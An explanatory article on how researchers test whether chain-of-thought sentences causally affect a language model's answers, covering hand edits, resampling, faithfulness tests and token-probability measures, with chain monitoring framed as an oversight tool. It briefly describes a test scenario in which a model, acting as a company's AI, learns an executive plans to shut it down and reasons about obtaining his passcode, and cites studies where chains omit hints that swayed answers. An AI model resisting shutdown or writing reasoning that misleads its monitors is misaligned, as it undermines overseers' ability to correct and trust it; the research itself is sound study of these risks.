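# Resampling versus Hand-Editing a Language Model's Chain of Thought

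## What is being tested when a reasoning step is changed?

A chain of thought (CoT), also called a reasoning trace, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. It usually mixes restatements of the problem, plans, calculations and second thoughts, and it can run to thousands of words. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write such text at length.

Researchers test whether a sentence in the chain of thought affects the answer by changing that sentence and observing what the model writes next. In a hand edit, they insert, delete or rewrite text themselves. In resampling, they discard the sentence and everything after it, then let the model generate again from that point, usually many times. The two methods do not always lead to the same conclusion about a sentence.

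The verdict matters because people read chains of thought to judge why a model acted as it did. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) count this kind of monitoring among the most effective oversight tools for current systems. They also document its weakening, noting that in September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well overseers can monitor the chains of its GPT-6 Astra model. Researchers rely on the chains too. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,000 papers on the technique from 2024 and 2025 and estimated that 21.7% base a central claim on treating the chain as an account of the model's internal computation.

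Reading a chain of thought is a poor way to tell which sentences affected what the model wrote later. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people chains that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems. For each marked sentence, participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, had made the model write something different there. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the influential sentence was a filler line, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", rather than the one that stated the distance. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give a similar example from a geometry problem. One sentence questions whether the problem setup was misread, and a later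 one questions whether point A was misplaced. Only the later sentence changed the probability of the model's eventual answer, raising it from about 52% to about 94%.

### One prompt, many chains

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the network processes the prompt and everything the model has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the network runs again. An early sentence can therefore affect the answer directly, because the network still processes it when computing the answer, and indirectly, by making the sentences in between more or less likely.

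Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 1, the program uses the network's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favor the more probable tokens, so chances of 80% and 20% for two tokens become 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, and one prompt gives one chain. Levy and colleagues used temperature 0 so that if a sentence came out differently, only the removal could explain it. This also meant they saw only one chain per prompt. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) sampled at 0.7 and argues that a single chain is inadequate evidence about a model that could have written many others.

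*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how many other chains of thought a model could have produced. It uses ten hard mathematics problems, selected because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time when given the same prompt. The chains studied averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Each token was sampled, and a different choice at any of them could have changed the rest of the chain.

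A step is one unit of the chain of thought. Bogdan and colleagues treat each sentence as a step, arguing that single tokens mean little by themselves and a paragraph tends to combine several pieces of reasoning. Levy and colleagues do the same, while Du and colleagues split the chain at blank lines, so a step can be longer in one set of results than in another. The prefix is the prompt plus all the reasoning up to the point where the experimenter intervenes. A rollout is a complete continuation from a prefix, ending in an answer or an action, and the model can write many rollouts from the same prefix.

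If 70 of 100 rollouts from a prefix end in the answer "50" and 30 end in other numbers, those shares estimate the answer distribution at that prefix. An edit's effect should be measured by how much this distribution changes. A model that gives an answer 70% of the time will often give a different one on a second run without any edit, so one changed answer after an edit proves little about the edit's effect. Even with 100 rollouts, chance typically moves a rate near 50% by about five percentage points.

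The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence condenses the gap between two answer distributions, P and Q, into one number:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) )

The sum is over every possible answer *a*. It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as P gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under Q.

### Six changes to one trace

Take an invented problem. A baker fills 6 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 40 rolls; how many remain? A model writes four steps and answers 50:

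1. I need the total number of rolls first.
2. 6 × 15 = 90.
3. The baker sold 40, so I subtract.
4. 90 − 40 = 50.

An experimenter who wants to know what "6 × 15 = 90" contributes has these options.

| Change | What the experimenter does | What the outcome bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate | Keeps the chain up to "6 × 15 = 90", drops the rest and makes the model answer at once | Whether the model can already give 50 at that point |
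| Delete | Removes "6 × 15 = 90" and leaves the other steps | Whether 50 survives without the line |
| Insert | Adds "But one full tray fell on the floor" after it | Whether the model takes up the new claim and answers 35 |
| Replace | Writes "6 × 15 = 80" in its place, drops the later steps and lets the model go on | Whether the error carries through to an answer of 40 |
| Paraphrase | Writes "Six trays of fifteen make ninety rolls" | Whether the exact wording matters, beyond its meaning |
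| Resample | Discards the line and all that follows, and has the model continue 100 times from "I need the total number of rolls first" | How the answers spread when the model writes its own next step |

Small choices within each option change what the experimenter learns. Deleting "6 × 15 = 90" but keeping "90 − 40 = 50" removes very little, since the model can still copy the 90. Bogdan and colleagues point out that truncation can make a useful step look useless. If the experimenter cuts after "I need the total number of rolls first" and appends a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", the model may well fail. The opening line then looks useless, even though the model, left alone, would almost always have gone on to compute 90 and reach the right answer. If the experimenter cuts at the same place but lets the model continue reasoning, truncation becomes resampling.

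The result of replacing a step can be hard to interpret. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) make edits of this kind, such as changing a "2" to a "7", and sort the continuations by whether the model carries on as if the error were not there, points it out and corrects it, or follows it to a wrong answer. In the baker example, an answer of 40 is good evidence that the model used the false line. An answer of 50 is ambiguous, because the model may never have needed the line or may have caught the mistake.

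Researchers make all these changes by prefill, which means they place text in the model's own turn and the model continues as if it had written that text itself. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, gives an example in which Claude is asked about its favorite color. The developer writes the start of the reply, up to "it would be green because", and Claude has to finish the sentence. Outsiders can no longer prefill Anthropic's newer models. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped support for prefill in February 2026, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any temperature but the default. Anthropic also returns Claude's reasoning to developers only in encrypted form, according to its *Preserved thinking*. These restrictions help explain why so much of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can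 download and run.

### Load-bearing is not the same as faithful

A step is load-bearing if removing or changing its content changes the distribution of answers, provided the content stays removed or changed. Deleting "6 × 15 = 90", for example, doesn't test its absence if the model writes it again one line later. Jia and Mu use "load-bearing" in nearly this sense, for how tightly the written tokens constrain what comes next.

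A reasoning step is faithful if it correctly describes the computation inside the network. Barez and colleagues describe a case where the two differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and researchers who traced its internal activity found features that worked like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60") running alongside features for calculation. When they asked the model how it had got the result, it described carrying digits. That explanation came after the answer, so it could not have influenced it. But if a model writes out the carrying first, later tokens can draw on the written digits, and the text can influence the answer while still misdescribing how the network produced those digits. A chain can also be unfaithful because of what it omits. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) notes that a chain can be necessary for the answer and still leave out information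 from the prompt that mattered.

A sentence can also accurately report a decision that it barely affects. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job candidates, and chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a decision not to interview 99% of the time. That sentence has a minuscule causal effect because the earlier reasoning has already determined the decision.

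Much of a chain may be such idle text. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the chains of three open models after every sentence and forced an answer each time. Confidence in the final answer typically jumped at a single sentence and then stayed up, even though the text that followed often included doubts and rechecks. A recheck after the jump can be correct and still have no effect on the answer. The jump came after only 13–23% of the chain's tokens in gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. The study kept only chains that raised the model's confidence by at least 50 percentage points, so problems that needed no reasoning don't fully explain the idle text.

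Definitions of faithfulness differ on whether a step must affect the answer. Barez and colleagues count causal relevance as one of four conditions for faithfulness, along with soundness, completeness and the answer's dependence on the reasoning, so a step that has no effect on the answer cannot be faithful, even if it is true. Macar and colleagues treat causal effect and faithfulness as separate. Their separation suits editing experiments better, because changing a step and counting the resulting answers gives evidence about the step's effect but little about whether it describes how the network works.

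The size of the effect depends on whether one changes the text or the model's internal activations. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, chains of lookups among invented words and tested each stated step in two ways. When they rewrote the step to name a different word, the answer switched to the one that word implied in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and swapped in activations from a run where the step had named the other word, the answer switched in 76.9% of cases. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the stated steps matter, which is one possible interpretation. However, the edited word also stays in the text for the model to process again at every later token, so the two figures measure somewhat different things.

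### On-policy and off-policy text

The remaining distinction concerns where the new text comes from. Its terms are borrowed from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model is a policy in this sense, with the prefix as the situation and the next piece of text as the action. Training is on-policy when it uses sequences that the model itself sampled, and off-policy when the sequences come from elsewhere, such as another model. *MInTRL* (2026), a paper on training methods, sorts its comparison methods into these two categories.

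Macar and colleagues apply the terms to edits. An intervention is on-policy if the model "could have plausibly produced the new text" from the reasoning that precedes it, and off-policy otherwise. This test depends on how likely the text was given the prefix, a slight change from reinforcement learning, where it depends on which model generated the text. A sentence that the same model wrote in another chain can therefore be off-policy, and they count such transplants as off-policy, along with handwritten sentences and sentences from other models.

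In the baker's trace, "15 × 6 = 90" is on-policy after "I need the total number of rolls first", whether the model or the experimenter wrote it. "6 × 15 = 80" is probably off-policy for a competent model, though a weak one might occasionally make that mistake. Plausibility is a matter of degree, and the definition gives no cut-off. Deleting a step can also make the remaining text off-policy. Once "6 × 15 = 90" is gone, "90 − 40 = 50" uses a number that hasn't been calculated, which the model would seldom do.

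To get an on-policy sentence with a particular meaning, such as one that expresses doubt, an experimenter can sample many candidate sentences from the prefix and keep those with that meaning. This works only if the model sometimes generates such sentences at that point. If it never does, the experimenter has to take one from another source, and it will be off-policy.

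## What did the first editing experiments do, and what did they infer?

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set the pattern for most later editing experiments. They studied a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to act as a helpful assistant. The model predated reasoning models and wrote a chain of thought because the researchers opened its reply with "Let's think step by step". Its chains averaged four sentences.

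The questions came from eight multiple-choice benchmarks, including grade-school science (ARC Easy), algebra word problems (AQuA) and logic puzzles from China's civil service examination (LogiQA). For each question, the model wrote 100 chains of thought at temperature 0.8. After each chain, the researchers asked the model for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability of each option.

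The first editing experiments were meant to rule out three ways a chain of thought could mislead its readers. The reasoning might be post hoc, meaning the model had fixed its answer before writing the reasoning. The extra text might help only by giving the model more tokens over which to compute. Or the model's choice of words might carry useful information hidden from readers.

### Four tests

The researchers used two of the tests to check for post hoc reasoning. In early answering, they cut off each chain after zero sentences, then one, then two, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time.

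In the "adding mistakes" experiment, a second model, pretrained but without the assistant training, wrote the edit. It received the question, one sentence from the chain and three worked examples, and rewrote the sentence to include an error. Lanham and colleagues judged at least 80% of these errors plausible. They replaced the original sentence with the false one, discarded everything after it, and let the first model write the rest of the chain before answering.

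In one example, the model must work out what share of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own four or more. In its original chain, it multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. The false sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

Paraphrasing a chain of thought tests whether its wording carries hidden information. A language model that could not see the question reworded the first sentence of the chain, then the first two, and so on, and each time the original model regenerated the rest. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all the benchmarks, so the exact wording probably carried little information beyond its meaning.

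The filler test replaces the whole chain with a row of dots, up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for that question. The model then answers without reasoning. If extra tokens alone were useful, accuracy should have risen, but it did not, and on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA it fell slightly as the rows grew longer. Lanham and colleagues suggested that such filler text may lie outside the model's training distribution, so an edit could change an answer just because the text is unfamiliar to the model.

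### Scoring the edits

The researchers reduce the early-answering and added-mistakes results to one number each per benchmark, the area over the curve. The curve shows how the percentage of answers that match the full chain's answer changes with the share of the chain the model keeps. The score is the fraction of the graph above the curve, so it is zero if the answer matches wherever the researchers cut.

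In the baker's four-step example, suppose the model gives the answer 50 in 40% of cases with no chain, 40% after the first step, 80% after the second, 90% after the third and 100% after the fourth. The average height of the line is 70%, so the area above it is 0.30. For added mistakes, the bottom axis instead shows where the mistake falls.

| Benchmark | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
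|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Averaged over positions, a mistake changed the answer about half the time on AQuA and about 7% of the time on ARC Easy. A chain can also change answers without improving them. LogiQA has the second-highest scores in the table, but its chains raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

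The added-mistakes score is higher than the early-answering score on every benchmark. Part of that gap may be due to chance, because the model samples a new ending after each mistake. For the paraphrasing test, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often two independent chains agree, which shows how large this effect is, but they did not adjust the added-mistakes scores for it.

### From an unchanged answer to an unused step

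Lanham and colleagues reasoned that if a model stops updating its answer partway through the chain, it probably wrote the rest after the conclusion was already settled. If it gives the same answer after a mistake is inserted into the chain, it is probably ignoring the chain. They were cautious about inferring that an unused chain is unfaithful. They noted that post hoc reasoning can still be faithful, that each test addresses only one kind of failure, and that they had no independent view of the model's internal process.

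Even so, the paper uses unchanged answers to support a strong conclusion, that larger and more capable models write less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

But an unchanged answer can have several causes, and each implies something different about the step. In the baker's chain, for example, the final answer might still be 50 after "6 × 15 = 90" is changed to "6 × 15 = 80".

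The model may have settled on 50 before it reached the line, in which case no version of the line would have mattered and the inference holds. This is probably common on easy questions. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the model-size comparison on open models, counting how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain. Some small models gave the same answer because they favored a particular letter regardless of the options. Bentham et al. corrected for that habit and found that the rate of unchanged answers rose closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit). A model good enough to answer a question correctly with or without a chain will therefore look unfaithful on this measure.

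In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence. They gave four small models the same questions in eight languages and replaced one word of each chain with its opposite. On questions that mainly test knowledge, the edit shifted the probability of the answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. They infer that the models can recall the answer in English but have to rely on the written reasoning in Yoruba, where they have seen far less text. The Yoruba figure needs some caution because the models produced a usable chain and answer for only 35% of all the Yoruba questions, and those answers were barely more accurate than guesses.

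Alternatively, the model might have relied on its own "6 × 15 = 90" but given little weight to a line it didn't write that clashed with the rest of the text. The experiment would then show that the edited line had no influence, even if the original step did.

The model may instead have repaired the damage, by writing "wait, 6 × 15 is 90" or by recalculating without comment. The usual inference then fails, because the correct product is back in the chain and the model's restoring it suggests that it was needed. Such repairs are possible when mistakes are added because the model writes a new ending after the mistake. Lanham and colleagues do not report how often those endings corrected it. Four-sentence chains leave little room for corrections, whereas reasoning models can go back over an error at length.

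Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for such recoveries in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They changed one number in a correct solution to an arithmetic word problem, discarded the rest of the solution and let the model continue. They checked by hand that the false number would lead to a wrong answer if the model kept using it. When a model still got the right answer, they noted whether its continuation pointed out the error.

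All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. GPT-4 recovered most often when it could copy the correct number from earlier in the text. These differences would be unlikely if the models had already settled on their answers or ignored the altered line. So in at least some cases where the answer didn't change, including some where the model didn't mention the error, the model must have processed the false number and overridden it.

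Multiple-choice questions can also hide the effect of a mistake. Lanham and colleagues observed that when a mistake leads the model to a number that isn't among the options, the model often chooses the nearest one. In the television example, the nearest option to 6% was the original answer, 7.2%. If the model had chosen it, the test would have recorded no change, even though the model had used the false figure.

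### Corruption tests since 2023

Researchers still use the four tests to compare models and to judge attempts to improve them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use all four in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, with a separate Qwen model writing the mistakes and paraphrases. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a way to make chains more faithful, uses early answering and filler, and counts a higher rate of changed answers as an improvement. If answers stay the same partly because models repair the edited chains, a training method will score worse for producing models that catch errors.

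The tests have kept their names, but their procedures have changed. For early answering, *CASE* cuts the chain after every sentence, Sun and colleagues remove a third of it, and Resck and colleagues keep only the first third. When Resck and colleagues add mistakes, they put the original answer after the edited chain and measure its probability. The model doesn't write a new ending, so it has no chance to correct the mistakes.

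The two studies interpret a changed answer after paraphrasing in opposite ways. Lanham and colleagues would take it as a sign of hidden information. Resck and colleagues count it as reliance on the chain, because their paraphrases altered the text heavily and changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as the one-word mistakes did.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, extend the worry about strange text to early answering. Truncation can cut an explanation off mid-thought, so a drop in the model's confidence may reflect the odd input. They also evaluated four faithfulness tests on models whose knowledge they had altered, and none beat chance across all models and tasks.

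The same authors still found a use for the filler test. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reexamine a popular experiment that plants a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its chain does not mention the hint, the chain counts as unfaithful. In three small models, at least 80% of the chains for switched answers did not mention the hint.

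Zaman and Srivastava replaced each failed chain with a single "..." and asked for the answer again, leaving the hint in place. They treated whether the answer changed as evidence of whether the chain had contributed to it. Results varied widely with the model and the hint. When black squares marked the suggested option, the answer changed for 47 of 65 chains from Qwen3-32B on OpenBookQA. When the prompt's metadata revealed the answer, it changed for only 1 of 659 chains from Llama-3.3-70B. They also trained the smaller models to unlearn individual reasoning steps, and by that test more than half of the eligible chains from some models contained a step that mattered. They conclude that a chain can influence the answer, and be faithful in that respect, without mentioning the hint.

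Using filler this way assumes that "..." is equivalent to no reasoning and has no effect of its own. Zaman and Srivastava chose a single ellipsis because they had found repeated filler less reliable in earlier work, but a model asked to reason would still rarely write one. The unusual text could therefore be partly responsible for a changed answer.

An unchanged answer is just as hard to interpret in this setting, because the hint remains in the prompt and can produce the answer by itself. In another measurement, they gave Llama-3.3-70B the original question without any hint, together with a chain it had written when the hint was present. The chain alone shifted the probability of the hinted answer, even for the metadata hints, where the filler test had found almost no effect. The chains therefore had some influence, though the model could reach the hinted answer without them when the hint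 was in the prompt.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, go back to adding mistakes, with two changes. They alter one step, for example from "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and remove everything after it, so the model cannot write a repair. And they measure confidence instead of counting changed answers. Let M be the margin by which the model's raw score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the best wrong one. The effect of the corruption is

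100 × (M_clean − M_corrupt) / |M_clean|

A result of 100 means that the corruption erased the margin, and a negative result means that the model became more confident. (The paper also divides each margin by a constant for the model, which cancels out here.)

Ye and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On grade-school arithmetic, the score was about 96 for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61 for Gemma-2-9B. On logic puzzles about invented creatures, Gemma scored −52 while answering 99% of the questions correctly. They take this as a sign that its written reasoning was a distraction from an answer it had already computed.

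They also report that corrupting a step has the largest effect 70–85% of the way through a chain and that the effect then fades, and they suggest that models could drop the text beyond that point. The results vary by task, however, and on the logic puzzles the effect was largest at the last step for two of the three models.

This inference depends on the corrupted text being ordinary enough that any loss of confidence comes from its content. Ye and colleagues tried to ensure this with a filter. An altered chain had to be within two tokens of the original's length, and its perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text's tokens are under the model, on average) could be at most 1.5 times the original's for arithmetic and 3.5 times for the other tasks. The filter excludes gibberish, but an average can stay low even when a single digit is very improbable, so "15 × 2 = 32" can pass even though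 the model would almost never write it.

Removing the later steps keeps the model from correcting the corrupted step in writing, but it also makes a low score ambiguous, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. The model may have made little use of that step, or the steps before it may already have been enough to give the answer.

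## Why should a sentence's origin matter if the model reads only text?

A sentence that a person types into a chain of thought has the same effect on what follows as the identical sentence sampled by the model, because the model's input doesn't record who wrote it. A sentence's origin matters only indirectly, since people tend to write different sentences from the ones sampled from the model.

### Typed and sampled tokens

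A tokenizer converts text into a list of integers, one for each token, before the network processes it. At each position, the network computes numbers called keys and values, which later positions use to draw on that token. These stored numbers are the attention state. They depend on the token, the tokens before it and the network's weights, which stay fixed while the model runs. The network computes the next token's probabilities from the attention state.

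Suppose the sampling program draws "Wait". The program adds the integer for "Wait" to the list, and the network computes keys and values for the new position. If a person types "Wait" instead, the program adds the same integer and the network computes the same keys and values, so all the later probabilities are the same too. If c is the prefix, s the added sentence and y₁ … yₙ the tokens of a continuation, the probability of that continuation is

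P(y | c, s) = p(y₁ | c, s) · p(y₂ | c, s, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | c, s, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends only on the tokens so far, the weights and the sampling settings, not on who or what chose the tokens of s.

Software for running models relies on this. The open-source program vLLM saves attention states so that it can reuse them when a new request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the program identifies each saved block by the tokens in the block and all the tokens before it. It can add labels for things like attached images, but not for who wrote the tokens. In one example, a block contains the last two tokens of a prompt and the first two that the model sampled, and vLLM saves it like any other block.

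Any plan the model has formed before a sentence is part of the attention state for the prefix, which is the same whether the model samples the next sentence or a person types it, so sampling doesn't give the model a plan it would otherwise lack. A typed sentence may conflict with the existing plan, but so may an unlikely sampled one.

The equivalence holds only if the whole list of tokens matches, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. It therefore holds for prefill but not for a sentence the experimenter puts in the user's message. Matching text is not quite enough, because different lists of tokens can spell the same text. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", which a program may turn into "HAV" and "ING" when it later converts the text back into tokens. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair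 Encodings* (Vieira et al., 2025) points out that models give some probability to a huge number of splits that their tokenizers would never produce.

These mismatches are usually a small problem. Models mostly generate the standard split, according to *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025). In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split entire prompts at random and found that three instruction-tuned models kept, on average, 93%, 88% and 73% of their usual performance. One odd split should do far less damage. But models without instruction training treated the odd splits as misspellings and began to imitate them, so a split inside the model's own turn might matter more than one in a question. An experimenter can avoid the problem by saving the tokens themselves, which vLLM now returns on request.

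A model's token probabilities can vary slightly between runs on identical text, because graphics chips round their results and the order of operations depends on what else the chip is processing. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran identical inputs 50 times and found that about 90% of token probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, while about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. Two runs on the same typed text also differ in this way, so the noise gives no reason to treat typed and sampled text differently.

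"Off-policy" therefore describes the chosen text, regardless of who typed it. A sampling program chooses sentences in proportion to their probability under the model. Experimenters usually choose a sentence for its meaning, and many sentences with the right meaning are ones the model would hardly ever write at that point.

### How unusual is a sentence?

The most direct measure is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence after the given prefix. For a sentence with tokens s₁ … sₘ,

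log P(s | c) = Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | c, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of 10% has a surprise of 2.3 nats, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a surprise of 6.9 nats.

Suppose the model is working on the baker problem and has just written "I need the total number of rolls first. 6 × 15 = 90." An experimenter wants to add an expression of doubt and has two candidates, one sampled and one handwritten. The probabilities here are invented.

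| Sampled token | Probability | Handwritten token | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.10 | Actually | 0.02 |
| , | 0.90 | , | 0.80 |
| is | 0.20 | I | 0.10 |
| that | 0.60 | doubt | 0.001 |
| right | 0.70 | it | 0.25 |
| ? | 0.95 | . | 0.90 |
| Whole sentence | 0.0072 | Whole sentence | 0.00000036 |

Both sentences express doubt about the product, but the model would write "Wait, is that right?" about once in 140 attempts and "Actually, I doubt it." about once in 2.8 million. The average surprise per token is 0.82 nats for the first sentence and 2.47 nats for the second. The word "doubt" accounts for nearly half of the second sentence's total surprise.

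A sentence's total probability is hard to interpret on its own because longer sentences are nearly always less probable. A sampled sentence of 30 tokens with an average surprise of 0.82 nats would be far less probable than the handwritten one above. Averaging over tokens corrects for length but, like perplexity, can hide a single very improbable word.

A token's surprise also has to be compared with how uncertain the model was at that position. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

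H = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 nats if two tokens each have probability 0.5. It equals the average surprise of a token sampled at temperature 1.

Suppose the only possible first tokens after "6 × 15 = 90." are "The" (60%), "So" (20%), "Wait" (10%), "Now" (6%), "Actually" (2%) and "Then" (2%). The entropy, or average surprise, is 1.18 nats. "Wait" has a surprise of 2.30 nats, which is 1.1 above the average, and "Actually" is 2.7 above it. In text sampled at temperature 1, some tokens are above the average for their position and some are below it, and the differences roughly cancel out over a long stretch. A sentence whose tokens stay well above the average is probably off-policy.

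Sampling settings can also rule a sentence out completely. With top-p sampling, the program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws only from that set. If p is 0.95, the set here is "The", "So", "Wait" and "Now", which add up to 96%. The program can never draw "Actually" at this position, however many times the experimenter resamples. Macar and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. If the program applies the temperature first, "Now" drops out as well and the chance of "Wait" falls to about 6%.

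### Style and fit

A sentence can have a low probability for different reasons. The model might rarely use that wording, as when another model or a person habitually writes "I doubt it" where this one writes "Wait". Or the model might use the wording elsewhere, but rarely in that context.

Examples from Macar and colleagues show how an inserted sentence can fit its context poorly. They used a fictional scenario in which a model, acting as a company's AI system, learns that an executive named Kyle is about to shut it down. In one chain, the model guessed that another person might have Kyle's passcode, and a resampled continuation began "However, that's speculative," which clearly refers to the guess. In another chain, the researchers inserted the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The preceding sentence had only reported what an email said about who could start the shutdown,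 so it was unclear what the doubt referred to. The handwritten sentence uses common words, and the model might well write it in a different context.

Style and fit may also have different effects. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that a foreign style mainly affected whether models flagged inserted text as not theirs, while a clash with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answers. Token probability combines style and fit into one number, which may miss something important. In a test by Macar and colleagues, inserted sentences chosen with access to token probabilities still changed behavior less than resampled ones.

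### Entropy on a model's own text

A model processes a token the same way whether someone typed it or the model sampled it, but it may still respond differently to text it was unlikely to write. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models do respond differently, at least in chat. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and four other chat models answer the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" Then they fed all the replies to the Llama model and measured the entropy of its prediction at each token.

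Llama's entropy was lowest on its own replies, whether the text appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without any chat format. The gap was widest in the assistant's turn. The base version of the model, which has had no chat training, showed no such gap on the same texts.

Asvin G. and Lindsey had each of the five models process all five sets of replies, and each model had its lowest entropy on its own. If Llama's replies had simply been the most predictable, every model should have had its lowest entropy on them. The researchers fed in all of this text, including each model's own replies, so the models must have been responding to the content of the text and not to the act of generating it.

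The paper's main finding is that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text, across model families and sizes, but its direct comparison of sizes shows a smaller difference. Models with about 2 billion parameters had no advantage on their own text, and the advantage grew with size to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. That is equivalent to choosing among roughly 1.1 to 1.5 times as many equally likely next tokens on other models' text.

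Some of the larger contrasts compare different kinds of writing. For example, Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages, but web pages differ from chat replies in much more than authorship. The tests with matched questions are better evidence that authorship itself has an effect.

Chat training appears to produce the effect in stages. OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with published versions from each stage of training, showed almost no advantage on its own text as a base model. After training on example conversations, it had an advantage only in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between pairs of replies extended the advantage to the other formats, and reinforcement learning then increased it. The model did not generate the example conversations or the reply pairs during that training, so a model doesn't need to train on its own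 samples to develop the effect.

A model's own text can also be more or less familiar to it. When Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama to play one character while processing text it had written as another, its entropy was higher than when the characters matched. Entropy was lowest when Llama wrote and processed the text as its default assistant character. This supports Macar and colleagues' decision to count a sentence from the same model as off-policy if it comes from a different context.

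All these tests used chat replies, mostly to simple questions, rather than long reasoning traces. The models were also much weaker than the best ones available. They processed entire replies written by others, while an inserted reasoning step is usually one sentence surrounded by the model's own text. The size of the effect on a reasoning model is therefore unknown.

### How surprise changes the next prediction

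A second experiment comes closer to the insertion of a sentence. Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the context fixed, added a single token and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the model's first choice to much less likely ones. If H is the entropy before the token, S the token's surprise and ΔH the change in entropy, the results roughly followed a straight line:

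ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The slope, a, was similar for the chat model in a chat, the chat model on web text and the base model on web text. In all three cases, a more surprising token led to a less certain next prediction. In the baker example, the model should be less certain after "Actually" than after "Wait".

The constant, β, was near zero on web text but strongly negative in chat, so entropy in a chat reply fell even when the new token was only as surprising as expected. Text that stays close to the model's expectations can make the model increasingly certain. Even the base model's entropy fell steadily when it generated text at a low temperature, which favors unsurprising tokens, but stayed about level at temperature 1.

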